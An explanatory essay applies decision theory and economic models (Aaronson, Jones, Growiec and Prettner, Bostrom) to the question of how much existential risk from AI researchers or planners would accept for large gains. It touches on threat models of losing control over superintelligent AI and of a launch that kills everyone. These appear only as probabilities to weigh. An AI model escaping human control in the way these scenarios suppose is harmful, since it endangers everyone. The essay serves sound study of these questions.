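# How expected transformative payoffs shape researchers' tolerance for catastrophic risk

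## What does it mean to accept a risk of catastrophe for a great gain?

Many of the people who develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect very large benefits from it and also see a real chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He also listed the loss of control over AI systems and their use for bioterrorism among the risks. Some of the disasters researchers have in mind are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Does the hope of a larger success make people willing to accept a larger chance of such a disaster? If so, does that make races between developers more dangerous?

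Estimates of the risk from AI are high enough to make this a practical question. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collected several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment science), puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, has estimated 10% to 20%, Elon Musk as much as 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

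A figure such as Hubinger's is a risk estimate, the probability that a person gives to catastrophe, which AI researchers often call p(doom). A risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe that a person would accept in order to go ahead. Neither number determines the other, though they are easy to confuse because both are probabilities of the same event. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 10%, but one would accept up to 5% and the other up to 30%. The first stops work and the second carries on, even though they agree about the danger. They may differ in how good they think the outcome would be if the technology succeeded.

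The choices of two Anthropic researchers in September 2026 partly illustrate this question. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned and was leaving the industry. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, gave the estimate of more than 10%, and stayed. Hubinger may have the higher tolerance for risk, but the two may also disagree about the odds, and Stanciuc reports no estimate from Coxon. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, which is a different reason from thinking the gain is worth the risk.

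An estimate of risk can be compared with a tolerance for risk only if both concern the same event. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, but things could go "really, really badly" without causing extinction.

### The break-even risk

Decision theory has a simple benchmark for gambles of this kind. Let S be the value of success, Q the value of the status quo (what happens if nobody goes ahead) and D the value of disaster, with S better than Q and Q better than D. These values are utilities, numbers for how good an outcome is, which one can weigh by probabilities. If p is the probability of disaster, going ahead yields S with probability 1 − p and D with probability p. Its expected value is higher than that of the status quo when

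(1 − p)S + pD > Q.

Collecting the terms in p gives S − p(S − D) > Q, and hence

p < (S − Q)/(S − D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which going ahead and not going ahead have the same expected value. The numerator is the value success would add to the status quo, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best outcome and the worst.

If disaster is valued at 0 and the status quo at 1, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/S, which gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a status quo half as good.

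| Value of success (S) | Break-even risk if Q = 1 | Break-even risk if Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |

A larger upside, S, raises the break-even risk, but each further increase adds less. Going from 2 to 10 adds forty percentage points, and going from 10 to 100 adds only nine. This flattening is less reassuring than it may seem, since it occurs because no probability can exceed 100%. The gamble needs a 1/S chance of success to break even, which halves every time S doubles. At S = 100, a 1% chance of survival is enough.

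A worse status quo also raises the break-even risk. Q stands for the future without the technology, which may be worse than the present, so someone who expects a nuclear war or an ecological collapse has less to lose by gambling. Amodei's remark that not building AI either forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" is an argument about Q. The break-even risk also depends on D, which need not be 0. With S = 10 and Q = 1, lowering D from 0 to −10 cuts the break-even risk from 90% to 45%.

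A flight is usually worth only slightly more to a passenger than staying at home or taking another airline. With D = 0 and Q = 1, if S is 1.001, the break-even risk is about 0.1%, and a 10% risk is absurd. S is presumably much larger for a technology that might end disease, but it need not be enormous to justify a large risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% only has to value success at more than 1.25. The plane comparison still raises the problem of consent, because passengers choose to board, while most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have had no say. The formula doesn't determine whose S, Q and D should be used.

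A more serious limit is that p may not be fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on what builders and governments do, so people must ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a similarly conditional forecast in Axios. He expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) "without more robust alignment".

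If that is right, the break-even formula covers too few options. Suppose S = 10, D = 0 and the present risk is 20%, so going ahead now has an expected value of 8. If a delay for safety work would cut the risk to 10%, the expected value would rise to 9. Waiting is then better as long as the delay itself loses less than 1, which is the entire value of the status quo on this scale. This holds even though 20% is far below the break-even risk of 90%. The benefit of cutting the risk by ten points is a tenth of S, so it grows with the upside. A person who expects a utopia therefore has more reason to gamble if the choice is now or never, but more reason to wait if waiting reduces the risk. The choice depends on how much is lost by waiting, which may also include a share of the upside if people die in the meantime whom the technology would have saved, or if a less careful rival gets there first.

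### Aaronson's "Faust parameter"

Public statements about the gamble can omit how much risk the speaker would accept. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* quotes Musk as agreeing with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity is "about 10% or 20%", and as adding that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative one. In these remarks, Musk doesn't indicate the probability at which he would want to stop.

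In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked whether the language models behind ChatGPT should exist. He defined a person's "Faust parameter", named after the legendary scholar who trades his soul for knowledge. It is the maximum probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept if it meant everyone learned the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as they have answers. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

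Aaronson's reasons are mostly about knowledge. He said his wish to see such models continue came from "curiosity and wonder", and imagined a successor that could prove the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed), find the true quantum theory of gravity, explain what preceded the Big Bang or shed light on consciousness. He would not want the answers if extinction were sure to follow at once. He also argued that refusing a technology can do harm. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain that they were saving the world, he wrote, but they prolonged its reliance on fossil fuels. He described himself as a long-standing pessimist about climate, war and democracy who wanted to see whether AI could help. In the formula, his curiosity belongs to S and his pessimism to Q.

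Aaronson's 2% is cautious compared with the break-even risk. If 2% were his break-even risk, then with D = 0 and Q = 1, S would be about 1.02, meaning that the answers to all the great questions would make the world only about 2% better. He may value them that little, but it seems likelier that he did not calculate the figure from expected value, and that it includes some reluctance to stake everyone's life, which such a calculation leaves out. A person's tolerance can be well below the break-even risk implied by their values. Calculated figures can be higher, as some are in the economist Chad Jones's model of AI and growth.

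Several readers mistook the 2% for a risk estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson thought the probability of catastrophe was "merely" 2%, and Aaronson pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, also at around 2%. He gave a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", to the race playing a central role in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

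One commenter on the original post distinguished the estimated risk from the risk Aaronson would tolerate. This reader argued that no reasonable estimate of the danger could be below 0.3, so a tolerance of 0.02 was inconsistent with Aaronson's position. Whether or not 0.3 is right, this is the right form of objection because it compares an estimate with a tolerance. Aaronson's own figures for the two are equal, so the case for going ahead would be close to a tie if there were nothing else to consider. The chance that AI would prevent other catastrophes favours going ahead. Even before AI, Aaronson had put the probability of existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, from nuclear war, runaway climate change and other causes. If AI removes as much of that danger as it adds, the total does not rise, and a person can favour building it without tolerating any extra risk.

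Both the potential gain and the estimated danger have since changed. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove a generalised form of that conjecture, in 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code. That settles one question on the 2023 list, though another, the P versus NP problem, is still open. Each answer obtained without a catastrophe reduces what could be gained by risking one. As for the danger, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson conceded that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI is likely to destroy humanity, had been right. This change in his view of the danger is compatible with an unchanged Faust parameter, because a person with a fixed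 tolerance for risk will stop accepting the gamble once their estimate of the risk exceeds that tolerance.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, objected to the 2023 post on different grounds. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on Astral Codex Ten, he grants that science and technology are very good bets but adds that one should never bet everything, even on a good bet. If humanity tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly, a few people die in accidents and the rest live in plenty. If it tries ten like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone is left is 1 in 1,024. Someone who goes by expected value alone might still take all ten gambles. If each success triples the value of the world, each gamble multiplies expected value by 1.5 and ten multiply it by about 58, but all of that expected value comes from the one case in 1,024 in which people survive.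 The argument is weaker if superintelligence is a gamble humanity takes only once, but it is hard to see what would guarantee that, and the advice against betting everything applies to a single bet too.

### How hope could change what researchers do

A researcher who expects a transformed world may accept more risk without changing their estimate of how large the risk is. This fits the break-even formula, in which a larger S raises the tolerable chance of catastrophe. Such a researcher might put the chance of disaster at 20% and still think the gain is worth it.

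Hope may also make the danger look smaller. Someone who dwells on the diseases that could be cured may come to think disaster less likely, although how good an outcome would be is no evidence of how likely it is. This person's limit on acceptable risk can be as strict as anyone's. For example, a researcher who would never accept more than a 1% chance of catastrophe might go ahead because hope has lowered their estimate to 0.5% when it should be 5%.

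The break-even risk also depends on the value of being first. Suppose that if a competitor stops, a rival will certainly go ahead, with a probability r of disaster, and that the competitor would certainly forestall the rival by going ahead. Stopping then no longer preserves the status quo. With D = 0, it is worth (1 − r)L, where L is the value to the competitor of the rival's safe success, and the break-even risk becomes 1 − (1 − r)L/S. If r is 30% and the rival's success would be as good as the competitor's own, L equals S and the break-even risk is 30%, however large S is. In that case, going ahead is better than stopping only if the competitor's risk of disaster is lower than the rival's. If losing is worth only half as much as winning, the break-even risk rises to 65%. The difference between S and L is the winner's margin, which is how much better a competitor fares by winning the race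 than by losing it to a rival who succeeds safely, and it is zero for a utopia that everyone would share equally.

All three routes lead to the same visible behavior, so they are hard to tell apart. A survey that measures only p(doom) could detect a falling estimate but would miss a rising tolerance. Someone who builds AI while putting the risk at 20% reveals a tolerance of at least 20% only if stopping would have removed the risk. If a rival would run the same risk anyway, going ahead adds nothing to it. A cleaner test would give people the odds of disaster, vary the promised benefit, and have them decide whether to proceed both with and without a rival.

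## How much risk would an economic planner accept for faster growth and longer lives?

The break-even formula requires values for success and for the status quo. Economists typically supply them by imagining a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing, gives somewhat less weight to the distant future, and chooses the option with the highest expected total. The planner has no temperament or career interests to influence the choice, so any tolerance for risk must come from the assumptions about wealth and survival.

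*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a planner who is offered an AI that would speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. Charles Jones, who studies long-run growth at Stanford, wanted to find out which assumptions determine whether humanity should stop developing AI, not to settle the question itself.

### Running the AI one year at a time

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year for as long as society keeps it running. (American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years.) Each year of use also brings a 1% chance of human extinction, a figure that Jones says he made up for illustration. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. To keep the algebra short, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T), and the survivors consume e^(0.1T) times as much as today, forever.

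The planner also needs a dollar value for a year of life. Jones starts from the usual American estimate of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year worth $250,000. That is about six times average consumption, which he takes to be $40,000.

The planner then decides whether to run AI for one more year by comparing the gain with the expected loss. The gain is 10% of a year's consumption. The expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, because there is a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption. Both amounts recur in every future year and for every person, so the length of the future and the size of the population cancel out. The gain is larger, so the planner switches the AI on. The gain and loss are equal at a yearly risk of about 1.67%. At 2%, the loss is 12%, and the planner never starts, at any of the degrees of risk aversion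 that Jones considers.

A planner who does start taking the risk will eventually stop, because as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. How fast the value of an extra dollar falls depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. When consumption doubles, it falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. Economists call the case γ = 1 log utility, since utility then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

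At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain from growth. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when people are about 55 times as rich as today. Getting there takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

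These totals are a little lower than the break-even risks for the same gains. With log utility, a year's utility rises from 6 to 10, so a single gamble on becoming 55 times as rich would break even at a risk of 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The planner does better than break even by stopping as soon as another year is no longer worth its risk.

Faster growth raises the risk the planner accepts, but only slightly if utility flattens quickly as consumption rises. Suppose that AI delivers 20% growth instead of 10%, still at a yearly risk of 1%. By the same calculation, the accepted total risk rises from 33% to 50% with log utility, but only from 4.4% to 5.3% with γ = 2, because the extra growth adds less utility.

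The model flatters AI in one respect, because all growth stops when the AI is off. If ordinary growth of 2% continues without it, a year of AI adds eight points of growth instead of ten, and extinction destroys a future that was going to improve anyway. With log utility, the planner should then continue only while

8 > 6 + ln c + 0.02/r,

where r is the yearly discount rate and the last term is the value of the ordinary growth that extinction would forfeit. At a discount rate of 4%, the AI runs for 15 years instead of 40, and the total risk falls from 33% to 14%. At 1%, the planner never starts. With γ = 2, the planner refuses at any discount rate below 7%. Much of the one-in-three gamble therefore comes from comparing AI with stagnation.

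### One gamble, with riches or longer life as the prize

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year. The planner can either keep that growth rate permanently or adopt the AI and accept a one-time risk. Mortality is 1% a year, and the discount rate, net of births, is another 1%, so each future year counts for 2% less than the one before. Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% permanently and one that causes a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He then repeats both calculations for an AI that also halves mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

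| γ | Ceiling on a year's utility (today's is 6) | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, infinite consumption | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Most of the differences between the rows come from the limits on utility. When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility past a certain level. Infinite wealth would make a year nearly eighteen times as good as it is now at γ = 1.01, but only a sixth better at γ = 2.

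The 7.1% break-even risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 can be worked out by hand. A year's utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6/7, or 1/7. But consumption grows 2% a year even without AI, so the shortfall in utility, 1/c, shrinks by 2% a year. Discounted at 2%, a constant shortfall of 1 a year has a present value of 1/0.02, or 50, while one that shrinks by 2% a year has a present value of 1/0.04, or 25. This halves the break-even risk to 1/14, or 7.1%.

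Going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the extinction risk this planner would accept by only about two percentage points. At γ = 1 or below, utility is unbounded, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and it raises a philosophical problem about unbounded utility that no choice of economic parameters can settle.

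Longer life has a much larger effect than faster growth. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate on future years from 2% to 1.5%. A constant stream of wellbeing is then worth 1/0.015 instead of 1/0.02, which is a third more. If the status quo is worth 1 and success is worth 4/3, the break-even risk is 1 − 3/4, or 25%, even with no gain in income. In Jones's full formula, halving mortality and leaving growth at 2% gives 25.8% for γ = 2 and 25.4% for γ = 3. Raising growth to 10% as well increases these figures only to 29% and 26.5%.

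Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both are chances of losing years of life, and extra years are not subject to the ceiling that makes extra consumption nearly worthless. If γ = 2, an AI that halved mortality without raising growth would justify five times the risk of an AI that brought 10% growth and no cures. The kind of utopia a person expects therefore matters more than its size. Amodei hopes for both cures and abundance, but for this planner nearly all the value would come from the cures.

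### What a year of life is worth

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask a similar question and arrive at far lower limits. They compare 1.75% growth without transformative AI (AI that does all economically valuable work better than people) with much faster growth after such an AI has taken over the important decisions. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and γ = 1.5, which they regard as realistic, the planner would tolerate an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 0.001% at γ = 2 and 45% at γ = 1.

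Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk of 0.28% is lower than Jones's mainly because they place a higher value on life. A gloomier view of AI can't explain the gap, since they assume 30% growth and Jones assumes 10%. Their results are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which living is no better than being dead. At γ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six for Jones. If they used Jones's value of six and kept their own growth and discount rates, the tolerable risk would be about 16%.

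Both starting points have problems. Jones, Growiec and Prettner all set the utility of death at zero, which is harmless in itself because every scale needs a zero. The substantive assumption is the standard of living at which life stops being better than death. In Jones's model, this is about $5,700 a year, or a seventh of average American consumption, when γ = 2, and about $11,000 when γ = 3. Many people live on less and do not think they would be better off dead. Growiec and Prettner avoid this implication, but only by using a value of life about seventy times the one Jones takes from American estimates.

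Assigning disaster a value of zero also excludes outcomes worse than death, such as survival under permanent oppression. If the catastrophe were as bad as the ordinary future is good, the acceptable risk in Jones's model would fall from 29% to 17% for growth and longer life, and from 4.9% to 2.5% for growth alone.

The timing of the disaster also matters. Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a 3% discount rate, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to distrust the discount rate and the rest of the calculation.

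People also differ in how much they value a year of life relative to consumption. In Jones's yearly-risk model with γ = 2, somebody with half the average American consumption values a year of life at only two and a half times their own yearly consumption and would accept a total risk of about 11%, while somebody with twice the average would accept none. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggested that poorer countries might therefore be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI.

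By that reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, but Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than the average person, which in the model means a lower γ. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and think their careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. But γ comes from studies of how people handle money, and Growiec and Prettner admit that whether it also describes anyone's attitude to extinction is "uncharted territory".

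### Is extinction just everyone's death at once?

Jones's planner considers a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that whether people have reason to fear extinction more than an ordinary death depends on whom they care about. Let m be the yearly chance that an individual dies and M the yearly chance that humanity dies out. A purely selfish person survives t years with probability (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. Both risks enter this expression in the same way, so the selfish person has no reason to fear extinction more. For someone who cares about a family or a community, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.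 If births exactly replace the dead, m drops out and the weight on year t is (1 − M)^t.

The planner therefore values longer lives only because they make the population larger. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality means more people are alive at any time. If the birth rate instead fell by as much as the death rate, people would live longer, but the population would be the same size as without the medical progress. The planner's total would also be the same, because the planner treats a newborn as a full replacement for an adult who dies. The break-even risk for γ = 2 would then drop from 29% back to 4.9%.

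In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) showed how the accepted risk depends on population by letting AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The result varied with assumptions about the value of a larger population, which are unrelated to the danger of AI: the accepted risk was 52% if every additional person counted equally, 36% if value rose with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it flattened faster still. Jones's original setting gave 30%.

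The high figure still holds for a planner who cares only about people already alive, the case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's life-expectancy models explore. Births then drop out of the formula, and a discount rate of 1% again gives 29%. The result requires a reason to value extending an existing person's life over replacing that person with someone new.

Jones's most extreme figure, however, does depend on counting people not yet born. He lowers the discount rate until the birth rate exceeds it by 0.45 percentage points a year. Halving mortality then reduces the effective rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. For infinite consumption and γ = 2, the break-even risk rises to 91%. Without the gain in longevity, the lower discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because it raises the value of what would be lost without raising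 the gain.

### If waiting makes AI safer

All these limits assume that the planner must use AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and that his calculations apply only from that point. His one-time model can also be used to calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

Suppose γ = 2, the present risk is 4%, and the planner can wait one year while consumption grows by 2% and mortality stays at 1%. If AI would bring only 10% growth, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below 3.88%. If AI would also halve mortality, the risk has to fall below 3.42%, because people will die during that year whom the technology would have saved. That reduction is about five times as large, but still only about 0.6 percentage points. A person who expects longer lives from AI therefore has more reason to accept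 the risk now instead of waiting.

Whether a year's delay reduces the risk that much depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, more capable AI and safety research. The scenario starts from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development ran at full speed for eighteen months. If the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows the same path of development up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

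Jones's planner with γ = 2 would reject a 75% risk. The planner would accept an 8% risk if AI halved mortality, but not for 10% growth alone. The reduction from 75% to 8% depends on Gan's assumption that knowledge gained from today's models also protects people from later ones. Pausing is also risky in Gan's model, because existing AI systems can cause a catastrophe during the pause. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong that exposure.

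### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took the development of AI as given and asked what share of national income should go to making it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also pointed to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

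How much people should spend to reduce a danger depends both on what they would pay to remove it and on how much the spending would lower it. In Jones's main case, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and at most half of it is avoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Counting one future population the size of the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

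Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, the value placed on life and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending would barely reduce it. Gilson (2026) reported Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

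A higher estimate of the danger usually strengthens the case for spending to reduce it. If the initial risk is 2% instead of 1%, Jones's optimal spending share rises to 23.2%. Growiec and Prettner argue instead that people who acknowledge a risk of extinction become more impatient, because they may not be there to enjoy the future, and so invest less in protecting it. The two claims are compatible if the first concerns a risk that spending can reduce and the second concerns an unavoidable risk, which makes every other precaution less valuable. An unavoidable risk also makes gambling on AI more attractive. An unavoidable 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes would raise the break-even risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 8.6%.

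Higher expected benefits from AI also justify spending more on safety. Jones's optimal safety spending rises from 8.3% of GDP if life after AI is worth $5 million per person to 20.2% if it is worth $15 million.

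## Does the answer depend on whether future generations count?

Jones's planner would risk more for longer lives than for greater wealth, but how much more depended partly on how the planner valued people not yet born. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so it is a loss if a good life never begins, even though nobody suffers it. Bostrom has worked out what each view implies for the speed of technological progress in two papers published 23 years apart. He advises patience in the first and mostly haste in the second.

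### A prize that can wait

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom first argued that each year of delay in developing advanced technology forgoes a year of the happy lives it could support around a vast number of stars. He supposed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could sustain 10^10 people, which makes 10^23 people at a time. Considering only this loss, a utilitarian would want to develop the technology quickly.

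But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a decade's delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles the universe, rather than the speed of settlement.

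If future generations count, the size of the payoff is a reason for caution, because waiting does not forfeit it. Bostrom noted in 2003 that person-affecting utilitarians could accept only a modified version of this conclusion, since people alive today would die during a long delay.

### A prize that people may not live to see

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of existing people, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI and believe that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

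His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. A person who faces that same small chance of death every year lives for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

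(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. That is the break-even risk again, now with value measured in years of life. Disaster is worth 0 years, the status quo 40 and success 1,400. If each year of life after superintelligence were also ten times as good, the break-even risk would rise to 99.7%.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumption that ageing ends. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The model also counts a year of life in the thirty-first century as fully as one in the next decade. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the break-even risk to 44% for the same 40 and 1,400 years. These risks are still large, and they exceed those Jones's planner would accept because Bostrom assumes mortality falls to a thirty-fifth of its present level, while Jones assumes it only halves.

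### How long should existing people wait?

In Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. Waiting might therefore make sense, as it might for a patient who could have a better surgeon next year. But the model also assumes that 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who launches now has a 50% chance of reaching the long life that follows. Someone who waits a year has a 97.5% chance of surviving the year and then a 55% chance of surviving the launch, or about 54% overall, so waiting is better. If the risk starts at only 10%, launching now gives a 90% chance and waiting a year gives 97.5% of 91%, or about 89%. Launching now is better in this case because another year of research would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while the chance of dying during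 that year is 2.5%.

The best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to a threshold,

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly mortality before the launch, m₁ is the yearly mortality after it, and k is the rate of safety progress (0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year). With Bostrom's figures, the threshold is about 19%. He then adds three refinements one after another, and the table shows what each does to the best waiting time if safety improves by 10% a year.

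| Model | Start at 5% risk | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years | 15% |
| Adding a life twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years | 25% |
| Adding diminishing value of life-years | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years | 18–22% |

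In the pure longevity model, discounting lengthens the wait before launch because it reduces the value of distant centuries more than the value of the next few decades, which an early launch would endanger. But if life after superintelligence is sufficiently better than life now, a higher discount rate shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. For example, if life becomes twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

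The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Drawing on studies of how people value years of life, Bostrom sets a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26. At that value, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. Anyone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but would still launch superintelligence at a risk of around 20%.

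The planner waits longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate speed. From a starting risk of 50% in the longevity model, the planner launches at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, waits 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and waits less than a year if it falls by 99%. Waiting is not worthwhile if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Even at intermediate speeds, the wait is very long only if the starting risk is very high. Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic, so the models cannot be used to set a launch date.

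### Why a far better utopia barely moves the date

If the choice is between superintelligence now and never, a better utopia pushes the break-even risk towards 100%. A planner who can choose the date stays more cautious. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the best wait is 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. The wait falls to 4.1 years if it is ten times as good, and to 3.6 years if it is 1,000 times as good.

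The effect levels off because the gain and the loss from waiting both grow with the prize. Another year of research raises the chance of getting the prize, while another year of deaths and discounting lowers its expected value. Making the prize a hundred times larger multiplies both the gain and the loss by a hundred, so their balance does not change. Only the value of the ordinary years lived before the launch, a minor reason to wait, does not grow. Once the prize is large enough to make those years negligible, increasing it further has almost no effect on the decision.

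In this example the threshold never rises above 34%, even for an infinite payoff. If safety improved by 50% a year, the maximum would be about 7%. A researcher who expects a thousandfold better world and can choose when to launch therefore has hardly more reason to accept risk than one who expects a tenfold better world. Anyone who defends a very high risk by pointing to the size of the payoff is assuming that it will not be possible to launch later, or that waiting will not make launching safer.

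### The old, the ill and the poor

Individual mortality can differ greatly from an average of 2.5% a year. Again assuming a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the longevity formula implies that a person with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. A person with ten years left should prefer to wait only four months, because they may otherwise die before the launch. Poor health and poverty also lower quality of life, so a sick or destitute person has less to lose if a failed launch kills them.

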